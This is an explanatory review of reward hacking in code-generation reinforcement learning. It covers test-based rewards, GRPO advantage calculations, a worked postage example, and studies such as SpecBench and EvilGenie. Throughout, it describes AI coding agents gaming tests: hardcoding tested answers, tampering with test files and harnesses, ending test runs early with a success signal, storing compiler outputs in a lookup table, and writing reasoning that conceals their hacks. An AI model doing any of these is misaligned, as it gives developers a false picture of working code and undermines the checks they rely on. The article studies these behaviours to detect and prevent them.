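# Reward hacking in code generation: code that passes tests but is hard to maintain, and the reward terms proposed against it

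## Tests as a training reward, and what maintainable code is

Reward hacking in code generation occurs when a language model in training earns a high score with programs that fall short of what its developers wanted. The score usually comes from tests, which are short pieces of code that call a program with a known input and compare its output with the expected answer. A program that returns every expected answer earns the full score even if nobody could safely change it a month later, because its layout, its naming and the dependencies between its parts don't affect the test results.

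This mattered less while a person read each change before it went into a product. Kadam (2026) notes in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, that language models now write a large share of new code. Once coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) write more than a team can read, tests become the only check on much of the code. In one early study that Kadam summarises, GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, developed faster for a while, but code complexity and the number of automated warnings rose and stayed up. Passing tests has also become a poor way to tell systems apart. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of bug fixes in real repositories, the leading system reached 97 percent by September 2026, and OpenAI had by then dropped the benchmark as contaminated.

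### From sampled programs to a reward

A language model writes a program one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt yields a different program on each attempt. The training software uses this variation by having the model answer one prompt many times and comparing the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with 16 answers per question and 32 questions per training step.

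The programs then have to be run, which is simple for contest problems because a compiler can check each program against a fixed set of test cases. DeepSeek's researchers chose such checks over a neural reward model, a second network that scores answers, partly because tests seemed harder to cheat. They had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models during large training runs.

Agents that work on whole repositories need a more elaborate setup. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, and has no network access, so it cannot look up the fix. The agent issues commands, reads the output, edits files and submits its work, and a verifier then runs the repository's tests and returns 1 or 0. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a further precaution. Its system extracts the agent's change to the source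 code (the patch), applies it to a fresh copy of the repository and only then adds the scoring tests, so the agent gains nothing by editing the tests it can see or by leaving a process running. Tests that an agent cannot read still shape its behaviour if its reward depends on them.

A test reward is a training reward that depends on whether, or how many, tests a program passes. Let o_t be 1 if the program passes test t and 0 if it fails, and let there be m tests. The two common versions are

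binary reward = o_1 × o_2 × … × o_m

pass-rate reward = (o_1 + o_2 + … + o_m) / m

The binary version gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to all others. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard recipe for software agents. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a model to repair deliberately planted bugs, and a patch earns a positive reward only if it applies cleanly, makes the target tests pass and leaves the other tests passing.

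The pass rate gives partial credit, but most tests in a repository already pass before the agent starts and only check that existing behaviour still works. Suppose an issue comes with eighteen such tests and two that currently fail. An empty patch scores 18/20, or 0.90. A patch that fixes both failing tests and breaks three others scores 17/20, or 0.85, so the agent does better by changing nothing. Xu and colleagues saw the effect of this kind of imbalance when they trained an open-weight model that initially solved 26.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues on a single attempt. Training on the binary reward raised that to 34.6 percent, while the run on the raw pass rate soon collapsed. Their own method, which gives more weight to tests that fewer patches pass, reached 38.3 percent. It still uses only test results, so two patches with identical results get identical final scores, however different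 their code.

### The group-relative advantage

A reward has to become a change in the model. Reinforcement learning does this by raising the probability of the tokens in answers that did well and lowering it for answers that did badly, which requires some baseline for "well". An older method, PPO, trains another network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the baseline is simply the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt together with the answer in question. The advantage of answer i, the number that sets the direction and strength of the push, is

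A_i = (r_i − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

where r_i is the reward of answer i.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a function to generate Fibonacci numbers. If the model writes four programs, and two pass the tests and two fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

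With a binary reward, the size of the push depends on the share p of the group that passes. The formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for a passing program and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failing one.

| Programs that pass | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| all, or none | 0 | 0 |

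In the last row every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. This is why Xu and colleagues object to the binary reward on hard problems, where every patch in a group may fail. The same happens on easy problems, because once every program for a prompt passes, a test reward no longer affects how the model writes them.

Researchers dispute the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to questions on which the answers hardly vary, and reports a proposal to drop it. Without the division, a question that the model almost always fails counts for less, though the rare success on it may be worth learning from. The division is a concern for code quality because it reinforces a lone passing program among sixteen nearly four times as strongly as a passing program in an evenly split group, regardless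 of the lone program's quality.

Basic GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If one of the two passing Fibonacci programs is a clean loop and the other has an unused import and a block of copied code, both get an advantage of +1. In the second program, training reinforces the copied block as strongly as the line that computes the result.

### Proxy and true objective

Developers want a coding model to write software that works and that others can keep using and changing. No one can compute that objective for the hundreds of programs in a training step, so developers use the test reward as a measurable proxy. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends basing the reward for code generation on execution wherever the program can run. It also observes that correctness, security, efficiency and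 readability compete with one another and are hard to reduce to a single number.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to stand for. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has much the same idea: the model does well on the proxy and not on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. They compare policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions (here, the model with its probabilities over programs). Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the average rewards that policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

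J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's proxy reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0. This reverses the owner's ranking, which values cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 2. However, a reward that leaves out only the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking, provided the robot follows a fixed plan.

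A test reward can be hacked even though it never scores a tangled passing program above a clean passing one. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy that chooses at random is allowed, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Suppose a clean passing program is worth 1 to the developer, a tangled passing program 0.5 and a failing program 0. Model A always writes clean code, which passes nine times in ten. Model B always writes tangled code that passes. Their average test rewards are 0.9 and 1.0, but their average values to the developer are 0.9 and 0.5. Training that moves a model from A towards B therefore raises the test reward, the only number recorded, while making the code less valuable to the developer.

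The theorem shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that training will produce it. The paper calls its definition conservative because it makes no assumption about the path that training takes. As evidence of how often reward hacking happens in practice, the paper cites an earlier set of experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to it in five of nine settings. Neither the theorem nor those experiments establish how often coding models drift towards tangled code, which would require evidence from code.

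### What counts as maintainable

The terms "clean" and "tangled" used so far are too loose to measure. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics, including maintainability. Its definition of maintainability, reproduced on the software-architecture site arc42, is roughly how effectively and efficiently a product's intended maintainers can change it. Such changes may fix faults, improve the product or adapt it to new requirements. The maintainers may be specialists, business staff or end users, and it is natural to count coding agents too where they will do the later work.

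Two of its subcharacteristics, analysability and modifiability, matter most for generated code. ISO (2026), a draft of the companion standard on measurement, describes analysability as how well someone can work out what a planned change would affect, diagnose a failure, or find the parts that need changing. Modifiability is how well someone can make the change without introducing defects or lowering existing quality. A function can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, ten copies of the same short calculation are easy to read, but a maintainer who changes the rule must find and edit all ten.

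Other characteristics in the standard are easy to confuse with maintainability:

- Functional correctness is the capability to give accurate results. Tests sample it directly.
- Performance efficiency covers time, throughput and the use of resources. The textbook recursive Fibonacci function takes three lines that any programmer can follow, and it needs about 40 billion calls to compute the fiftieth number.
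- Security covers the protection of data and defence against attack. A function that pastes a user's text straight into a database query may be tidy, correct on every test and open to anyone who types a malicious command.

Measurements as well as invented cases show that code can have one of these qualities and lack another. Among the results that Kadam collects, attacks in one benchmark succeeded against around half of the back-end programs that had passed their functional tests. In another study, GPT-4's solutions took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written ones. A third found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions by ChatGPT. The instruments differ too much to compare the sizes of these gaps, and several of the models are old. Still, Kadam seems right not to merge the four qualities into one score, because a gain in speed is very little evidence that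 code is easier to maintain.

Maintainability is also the hardest of the four to observe during training, because it concerns future changes to a program, and tests exercise only the program as it stands. The 2026 draft's measures of modifiability can be calculated only after someone has made such changes. One compares the time that modifications took with the time expected for them, and another is the share of modifications that maintainers completed on schedule without causing an incident. A training run needs a number within seconds, so developers use proxies such as complexity formulas, automated analysers and the ratings of other models.

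### Regularisers

A regulariser is a term that developers add to an objective to discourage unwanted solutions, including ones that score well on the rest of the objective. A weight sets the term's strength, from no effect at zero to outweighing the task at very high values.

GRPO already contains a regulariser. Its objective subtracts β × D, where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version, and β is the weight. Without such a term, a model can drift a long way for small gains in reward. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04, and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, a much weaker penalty. Because the term measures only how far the model has moved, it does not distinguish a move towards cleaner code from a move towards worse code.

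Developers can also put the extra term into the reward itself. DeepSeek's researchers first trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance fell slightly. For programs, a maintainability term similarly adds a code-quality score to the test reward. Because this score is part of r_i, it enters the group comparison, and two passing programs with different quality scores no longer receive the same reward.

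## How a test reward produces code that passes and is hard to maintain

A test reward can lead to hard-to-maintain code in two ways. The model may exploit the tests, either by writing code that checks for the tested inputs or by changing the tests or their settings. Or it may solve the problem properly but in badly organised code, which training does not discourage because the reward does not measure code quality. Better tests can expose an exploit, but no test of a program's outputs can distinguish a clean program from a tangled one that always gives the same outputs.

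### The postage example

One small function is enough to show both problems. A carrier charges 5 for a parcel of up to 1 kg and 2 more for each further kilogram begun, so a parcel of 2.5 kg costs 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Three visible tests determine the reward: 1 kg must cost 5, 2 kg must cost 7 and 4 kg must cost 11. Two held-out tests, which do not count towards the reward, check that 2.5 kg and 3 kg each cost 9. Suppose a model writes these five programs, where w is the weight, ceil rounds up and floor rounds down:

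```python
from math import ceil, floor

# REFERENCE
def postage(w):
    return 5 + 2 * max(0, ceil(w - 1))

# LOOKUP
def postage(w):
    return {1: 5, 2: 7, 4: 11}.get(w, 5)

# FLOOR
def postage(w):
    return 5 + 2 * max(0, floor(w - 1))

# LOOP
def postage(w):
    price = 5
    while w > 1:
        price += 2
        w -= 1
    return price

# TANGLED
def postage(w):
    heavy = False
    if w <= 1:
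        return 5
    else:
        if w <= 2:
            extra = ceil(w - 1)
            price = 5 + 2 * extra
            return price
        else:
            if w <= 4:
                heavy = True
                extra = ceil(w - 1)
                price = 5 + 2 * extra
                return price
            else:
                heavy = True
                extra = ceil(w - 1)
                price = 5 + 2 * extra
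                return price
```

| Program | 1 kg | 2 kg | 4 kg | 2.5 kg (held out) | 3 kg (held out) | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| LOOKUP | 5 | 7 | 11 | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 1 |
| FLOOR | 5 | 7 | 11 | 7 (wrong) | 9 | 1 |
| LOOP | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| TANGLED | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

All five earn the full reward, in both the binary and the pass-rate version.

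LOOKUP is an example of special-casing, in which code recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. LOOKUP charges 5 for every weight except 2 kg and 4 kg. A maintainer who has to raise the surcharge from 2 to 3 would find no surcharge in the code to change.

FLOOR contains an ordinary mistake, which is that it rounds down instead of up. Both give the same result for whole kilograms, and all three visible tests use whole kilograms. For any other weight above 1 kg, it charges 2 too little. LOOP is correct and easy to follow, although it looks quite different from REFERENCE.

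TANGLED gives the right price for every weight, but it repeats the pricing rule in three places and sets a flag, heavy, that it never uses. Raising the surcharge takes three edits. If the maintainer forgets the last one, only parcels over 4 kg get the wrong price, and none of the five tests would catch the error.

### Code that exploits the tests

An agent that works on a whole repository can exploit tests in more ways than a model that writes one function. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists seven behaviours that may let an agent pass without debugging the software as intended. The team used an automated review to look for these behaviours in a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at tasks built from real GitHub changes. Of all the attempts, 59.99 percent passed.

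| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Fits the code to tests, sample inputs or expected strings that it can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's own history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
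| Evaluation-harness tampering | Alters the test settings, such as which tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the finished patch itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

These behaviours make a passing test result less trustworthy, but they do not all make the code worse. An agent that copies the project's real fix may leave good code. Overfitting does more lasting damage because it builds details of the tests into the program. Tampering with tests weakens the checks that later maintainers rely on.

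The catalogue's example of overfitting comes from Carbon, a PHP library for dates and times. The agent was working on a calculation that kept returning 6 weeks and 3 days. It noted in its reasoning that the visible tests explicitly set the library's default conversion factors between units of time and required calendar arithmetic. It then wrote a check for whether the factors in use differed from the defaults. The new logic may be wrong for settings the tests do not cover, and it is hard to maintain because a later reader would have to find the tests to learn why the check exists.

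The percentages in the table cover behaviour that the review flagged as a possible route to an undeserved pass, which is not proof of cheating. The catalogue's example of test tampering is an agent that put a test for a bug into a new file after noting that it must not modify the existing tests. Attempts flagged for overfitting passed less often than average, but this does not show that overfitting is ineffective, because agents may turn to it mainly on tasks that they would otherwise fail.

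In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined the example solutions used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The agent's developers had selected these solutions because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that were not identical to the known correct fix and compared their results with those of the fix. Of these patches, 19.4 percent gave a different answer on an input that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong. When a second reviewer was added, the figure was 6.4 percent if both had to object and 10.5 percent if only one did. Both reviewers were language models, and no person labelled the cases.

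Some of the wrong patches clearly special-case the tests. One skipped the exact path that the test checks. Another checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a stored table, which makes it a real counterpart to LOOKUP.

Other failures are harder to classify. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model revised 220 patches that had failed a set of automatically generated tests, with those tests in view. Of the revised patches, 22 passed these tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. The model's parameters never changed, so showing a model the tests can be enough to cause overfitting without any reinforcement learning. Held-out tests, which the benchmarks SpecBench and EvilGenie also use, can find such patches, but they do not show whether a patch fails for the same reason as LOOKUP or FLOOR.

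### Whether training makes exploits more common

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) scored the same programs with two evaluators to test whether reinforcement learning increases hacking. The default evaluator supplied the reward. It ran the tests with pytest, a common Python testing tool, in a folder that also contained files written by the model, so a submission could interfere with the testing. The strict evaluator, which had no influence on training, called the function in a separate process and compared its answers with the expected ones as text.

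The researchers looked for three known exploits: ending the test run early with a success signal, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and adding a settings file that makes failed tests show as passed. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of these exploits, passed the default evaluator and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 programs labelled this way, and all were hacks.

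Four open-weight models were trained with GRPO for 500 steps: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The training set had 1,461 hard contest problems, and another 163 were held out. Passing the default evaluator earned 4 points if the answer contained a complete reasoning block, and correct formatting earned up to 1 point.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits. The default pass rates of all four models rose during training while their strict pass rates stayed near zero, and almost every passing program was a hack. Forbidding hacks in the prompt delayed the rise and modestly reduced it.

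In the other version, the models first trained on synthetic documents that described the exploits and called them misaligned, and the prompt did not mention hacking. Again, the default pass rate rose above the strict pass rate for all four models, and the three exploits accounted for most of the gap. The Qwen models passed some problems under the strict evaluator, but mainly by hardcoding the tested answers. The strict evaluator would also accept LOOKUP, since it used the same test inputs.

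The advantage formula helps explain why exploits spread on hard problems. Suppose one program in a group of sixteen uses an exploit and the other fifteen are honest attempts that fail. If all sixteen programs are correctly formatted, the exploit earns 5 points and each honest attempt earns 1. The exploit's advantage is then +3.87 and each honest attempt's is −0.26, so training makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely.

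Training can only reinforce programs that the model actually writes. If a model uses an exploit once in 100 attempts, about 15 percent of groups of sixteen attempts contain it at least once, compared with fewer than 0.2 percent if the model uses it once in 10,000. A model's habits before reinforcement learning should therefore matter a great deal.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Models had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. One file contained the puzzle and another tested the answer, and a model could earn the reward dishonestly by editing either file. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to do this, while the others got better at the puzzle.

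The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the tests, but 1.2 percent had done so by hacking. The models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacked solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result in the same environment. Ten percent of its demonstrations were hacks, and a model trained only on the test reward quickly learned to exploit it.

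The habit also carried over to ordinary programming exercises. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and showed them at most three tests per problem. They then measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by hardcoding answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4 percent in the original model to 41 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came from reinforcement learning. The models had learned to tamper with files while training on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they hardcoded answers, as in LOOKUP.

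Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to classify which of these programs were hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial. They did not treat a failed hidden test as proof of hacking, because ordinary mistakes can also make a program fail. Their measure should therefore count LOOKUP and leave out FLOOR, which seems the right distinction if the aim is to find out what training has taught a model.

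Reinforcement learning can amplify exploits that a model already produces occasionally, but it is less clear how much this matters in ordinary training. Hu and colleagues used an evaluator they knew was vulnerable and models that had already learned about its weaknesses. Rajan cites a preregistered GRPO experiment that checked for harm from leaky tests on short Python problems. The difference on held-out tests was only 0.20 points.

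### When every program passes

TANGLED contains no exploit, so an exploit detector has nothing to find in it. To see whether a test reward discourages such code, take the five postage programs as one GRPO group. All five rewards are 1, so each equals the group's mean and the standard deviation is 0. The advantage formula would then divide 0 by 0. Training software typically avoids this by adding a small positive constant ε to the denominator, which gives

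A_i = 0 / (0 + ε) = 0

In simplified form, the change that GRPO makes to the model is an average over the G programs in the group:

update = (A_1 × s_1 + A_2 × s_2 + … + A_G × s_G) / G

Here s_i is the direction in which moving the model's parameters makes program i more likely. If every advantage is zero, the sum is zero, however the programs are written. The penalty for moving away from the reference model may still have an effect, but it does not depend on code quality either. Training on this prompt therefore leaves TANGLED about as likely, relative to REFERENCE, as before. Updates from other prompts can still change the relative likelihood of the two programs, because all prompts share the same parameters.

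Groups that contain both passes and failures do produce an update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a compact formula for it when rewards are binary:

update = σ × (average s of passing programs − average s of failing programs)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This follows from the advantages. If a share p of the group passes, each passing program has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying this by the share p gives √(p(1 − p)), which is σ. The failing programs give the same number with a minus sign. When half the group passes, σ is 0.5. When fifteen of sixteen pass, it is 0.24, and when all pass, it is 0. Once more than half of a model's answers to a problem pass, further improvement therefore weakens the effect of the test reward on how the model writes the solution.

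Under this formula, a test reward can also affect style by accident, because one style may pass more often than another. Suppose four of eight programs pass, three of them tangled and one clean, and four fail, one of them tangled and three clean. Each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages of the tangled programs add up to 3 − 1 = +2, and those of the clean programs to 1 − 3 = −2, so training favours tangled code. The reward doesn't measure style itself, so training would favour clean code if the clean programs passed more often. Which style passes more often depends on the model and the problems.

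*DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO, reports that groups in which every answer is correct become more common as training goes on. Its proposed remedy is to keep sampling until the batch is full and every prompt in it has both correct and incorrect answers. This makes sense when the reward depends only on tests, because the other groups then provide no training signal. If the reward also includes a quality score, though, the same filter would discard groups in which all the programs work and differ only in quality.

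The problem extends beyond toy functions. *The Verification Horizon* notes that a bug fix can pass the tests whether it repairs the underlying cause or only suppresses the symptom. The Qwen team lists rewards that can distinguish the two as future work.

### Evidence that training makes code harder to read

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with PPO on contest problems that had 34 tests on average. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this reward to imitate human reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

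After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 47.9 percent of the trained model's incorrect programs, compared with 29.6 percent for the model before training. In one example, the trained model's program used nested loops and conditions without any helper functions. It passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3 percent of the full set, and its modular structure made the error easy to find.

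This experiment shows that a test reward can make code less readable, but the evidence is limited. The readability measurements cover only incorrect programs, which are closer to a convoluted version of FLOOR than to TANGLED. The reward was also very weak. Training on the full set of tests instead improved correctness, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Claims about "obfuscated" reward hacking are often about the reasoning a model writes before its answer rather than its code. Khalifa and colleagues summarise an experiment in which stronger optimisation led a model to write reasoning that concealed its hacks while it continued to use them. Hu and colleagues measured the same mismatch between reasoning and behaviour in the models trained on synthetic documents. According to a model judge, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30 percent of the Qwen models' confirmed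 hacks and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma. The code itself could be very plain, as with Gemma, whose usual solution was a single command that ended the test run.

Hu and colleagues did find misleading text inside code, but under different conditions. They had copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write solutions in sequence, giving each copy the previous copy's passing solutions as references. Comments that justified the exploit became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain through imitation, with no further training.

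There is weaker evidence that a test reward produces deliberately confusing program structure. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) defines 54 kinds of reward hack, including long chains of conditions, repeated blocks, control flow that obscures the logic and tiny optimisations that hide a program's purpose. TANGLED would fit at least one of these descriptions. But the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write their examples, as realistic conversations with and without hacks. The examples are therefore useful for testing detectors, but they don't show that a test reward produces such code.

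The claim that a test reward makes correct programs more tangled is therefore still a conjecture. Agents' code becomes more complex as they repeatedly extend it, but that alone does not show that the reward is the cause. Kadam discusses two aspects of training that might contribute to wordy code. Reward models based on human preferences tend to favour longer answers, and GRPO has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. This bias arises because the original method averages over the length of each answer, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. Both findings concern whole responses, which can include pages of reasoning, and Kadam found no study that directly measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

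## What held-out tests and coverage can detect

In the postage example, the held-out tests expose LOOKUP and FLOOR, which had passed every visible test. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turn this comparison into a number:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

LOOKUP passes all three visible tests and neither held-out test, so its gap is 1 − 0 = 1, or 100 percentage points. FLOOR passes one of the two held-out tests and has a gap of 50 points. REFERENCE, LOOP and TANGLED have no gap.

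### Single features and their combinations

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete system from a written specification and some starter code. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. An average task has 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and 93 held-out tests, which mostly check features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test checks all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so a fully correct program has no gap between its scores on the two sets.

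Zhao and colleagues used existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and did not train any models. The agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised the code over many steps, while an outer search program selected which version to develop further. Two of the three search methods favoured the version with the highest visible score, so this score served the same function as a reward in training.

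Across about 2,000 runs, the agents had nearly perfect visible scores in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores, depending on the search method. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

Gaps were also larger for larger systems. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests. Four features can combine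 in 11 ways and ten features in 1,013, so no test suite of ordinary size can check every combination in a large system.

The most blatant exploit came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a hash table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" computed a fingerprint of its input, looked up the stored result and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search replaced it with the table, a large version of LOOKUP, because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Selection alone caused this, since the model did not change.

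Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature as a separate piece that did not work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out tests. Its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join, because the parts of the program had no common record of tables and columns. This design flaw would probably trouble a maintainer too, since each new feature would need its own connections to all the others. Held-out tests can therefore reveal poor structure, but only where it already causes wrong results.

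To try to narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues added feature combinations to the visible tests and kept the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Their explanation is that extra tests help an agent that can build the combined features but had no reason to. When the combinations are too hard for the agent, more tests add conflicting demands on closely connected code, and the agent may patch one case and break another.

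### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, but one of their findings suggests that part of the gap has another cause. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. Weaker models may game tests more often, but they may also be worse at the parts of the task for which they get no feedback. An agent can keep correcting a single feature until its visible test passes, but it gets no feedback on combinations of features.

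Suppose an agent honestly implements every feature, and each feature works in 90 percent of the combinations in which it appears. If a held-out test combines four features and their failures are independent, the program passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the agent has also debugged each feature against that feature's visible test and passes all of those, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates would be about 34 points without any gaming.

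Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, provides real evidence of the same kind. Its developers never used SpecBench's tests. They used a different suite of more than 900 valid C programs, and the compiler handled all of them. On SpecBench it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of rejecting, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments.

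Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, while the visible tests cover only features of valid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but accepted every invalid one would pass 238 of the 299, or 80 percent, and so have a gap of 20 points. Zhao and colleagues count the real compiler's gap as reward hacking because its developers optimised it against tests that never included invalid code. That explains why the checks were omitted, but omitting them is quite different from storing answers in a table.

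An earlier version of the work, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, used an even broader definition. Agents tried to speed up routines for graphics processors, and a change counted as hacking if it made the routine faster in isolation without making a full training run faster. By this rule, 73.8 percent of the optimisations were hacks. Some agents exploited the measurement, for example by tailoring a routine to a narrow set of input sizes. But the rule can also count a real speedup as a hack, because a routine that takes up a tiny part of a training run can become faster without measurably affecting the total.

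A SpecBench gap is therefore good evidence that the visible tests overstate how well a program works. To conclude that the agent gamed the tests, someone has to look at the code, as Zhao and colleagues did when they found the table.

### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, judged held-out tests less favourably. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with the visible test cases, their expected answers and the script that ran them. An agent could hardcode the answers, read them from the file or edit the script. The researchers held out a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and used a model to classify the final program as a hack, a partial heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

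For 145 of the problems, the tests agreed with the problem statement. On these, Codex hardcoded test cases in 0.7 percent of its solutions, Claude Code in 2.1 percent and Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, some tests contradicted the statement or accepted only one of several valid answers, which can make them almost impossible to pass without hardcoding. Codex hardcoded answers to four of these nine problems, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. This suggests that faulty tests encourage special-casing, although nine problems is a very small sample.

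The held-out tests produced both false positives and false negatives. Across the three agents and the 145 sound problems, the published percentages correspond to nine programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Only two hardcoded answers. Three were heuristics, such as a program that handles small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones, and four were honest attempts that failed a single held-out test. Three other heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every test. Some hardcoded programs failed the visible tests, so a rule that flags only programs that pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one would have missed them.

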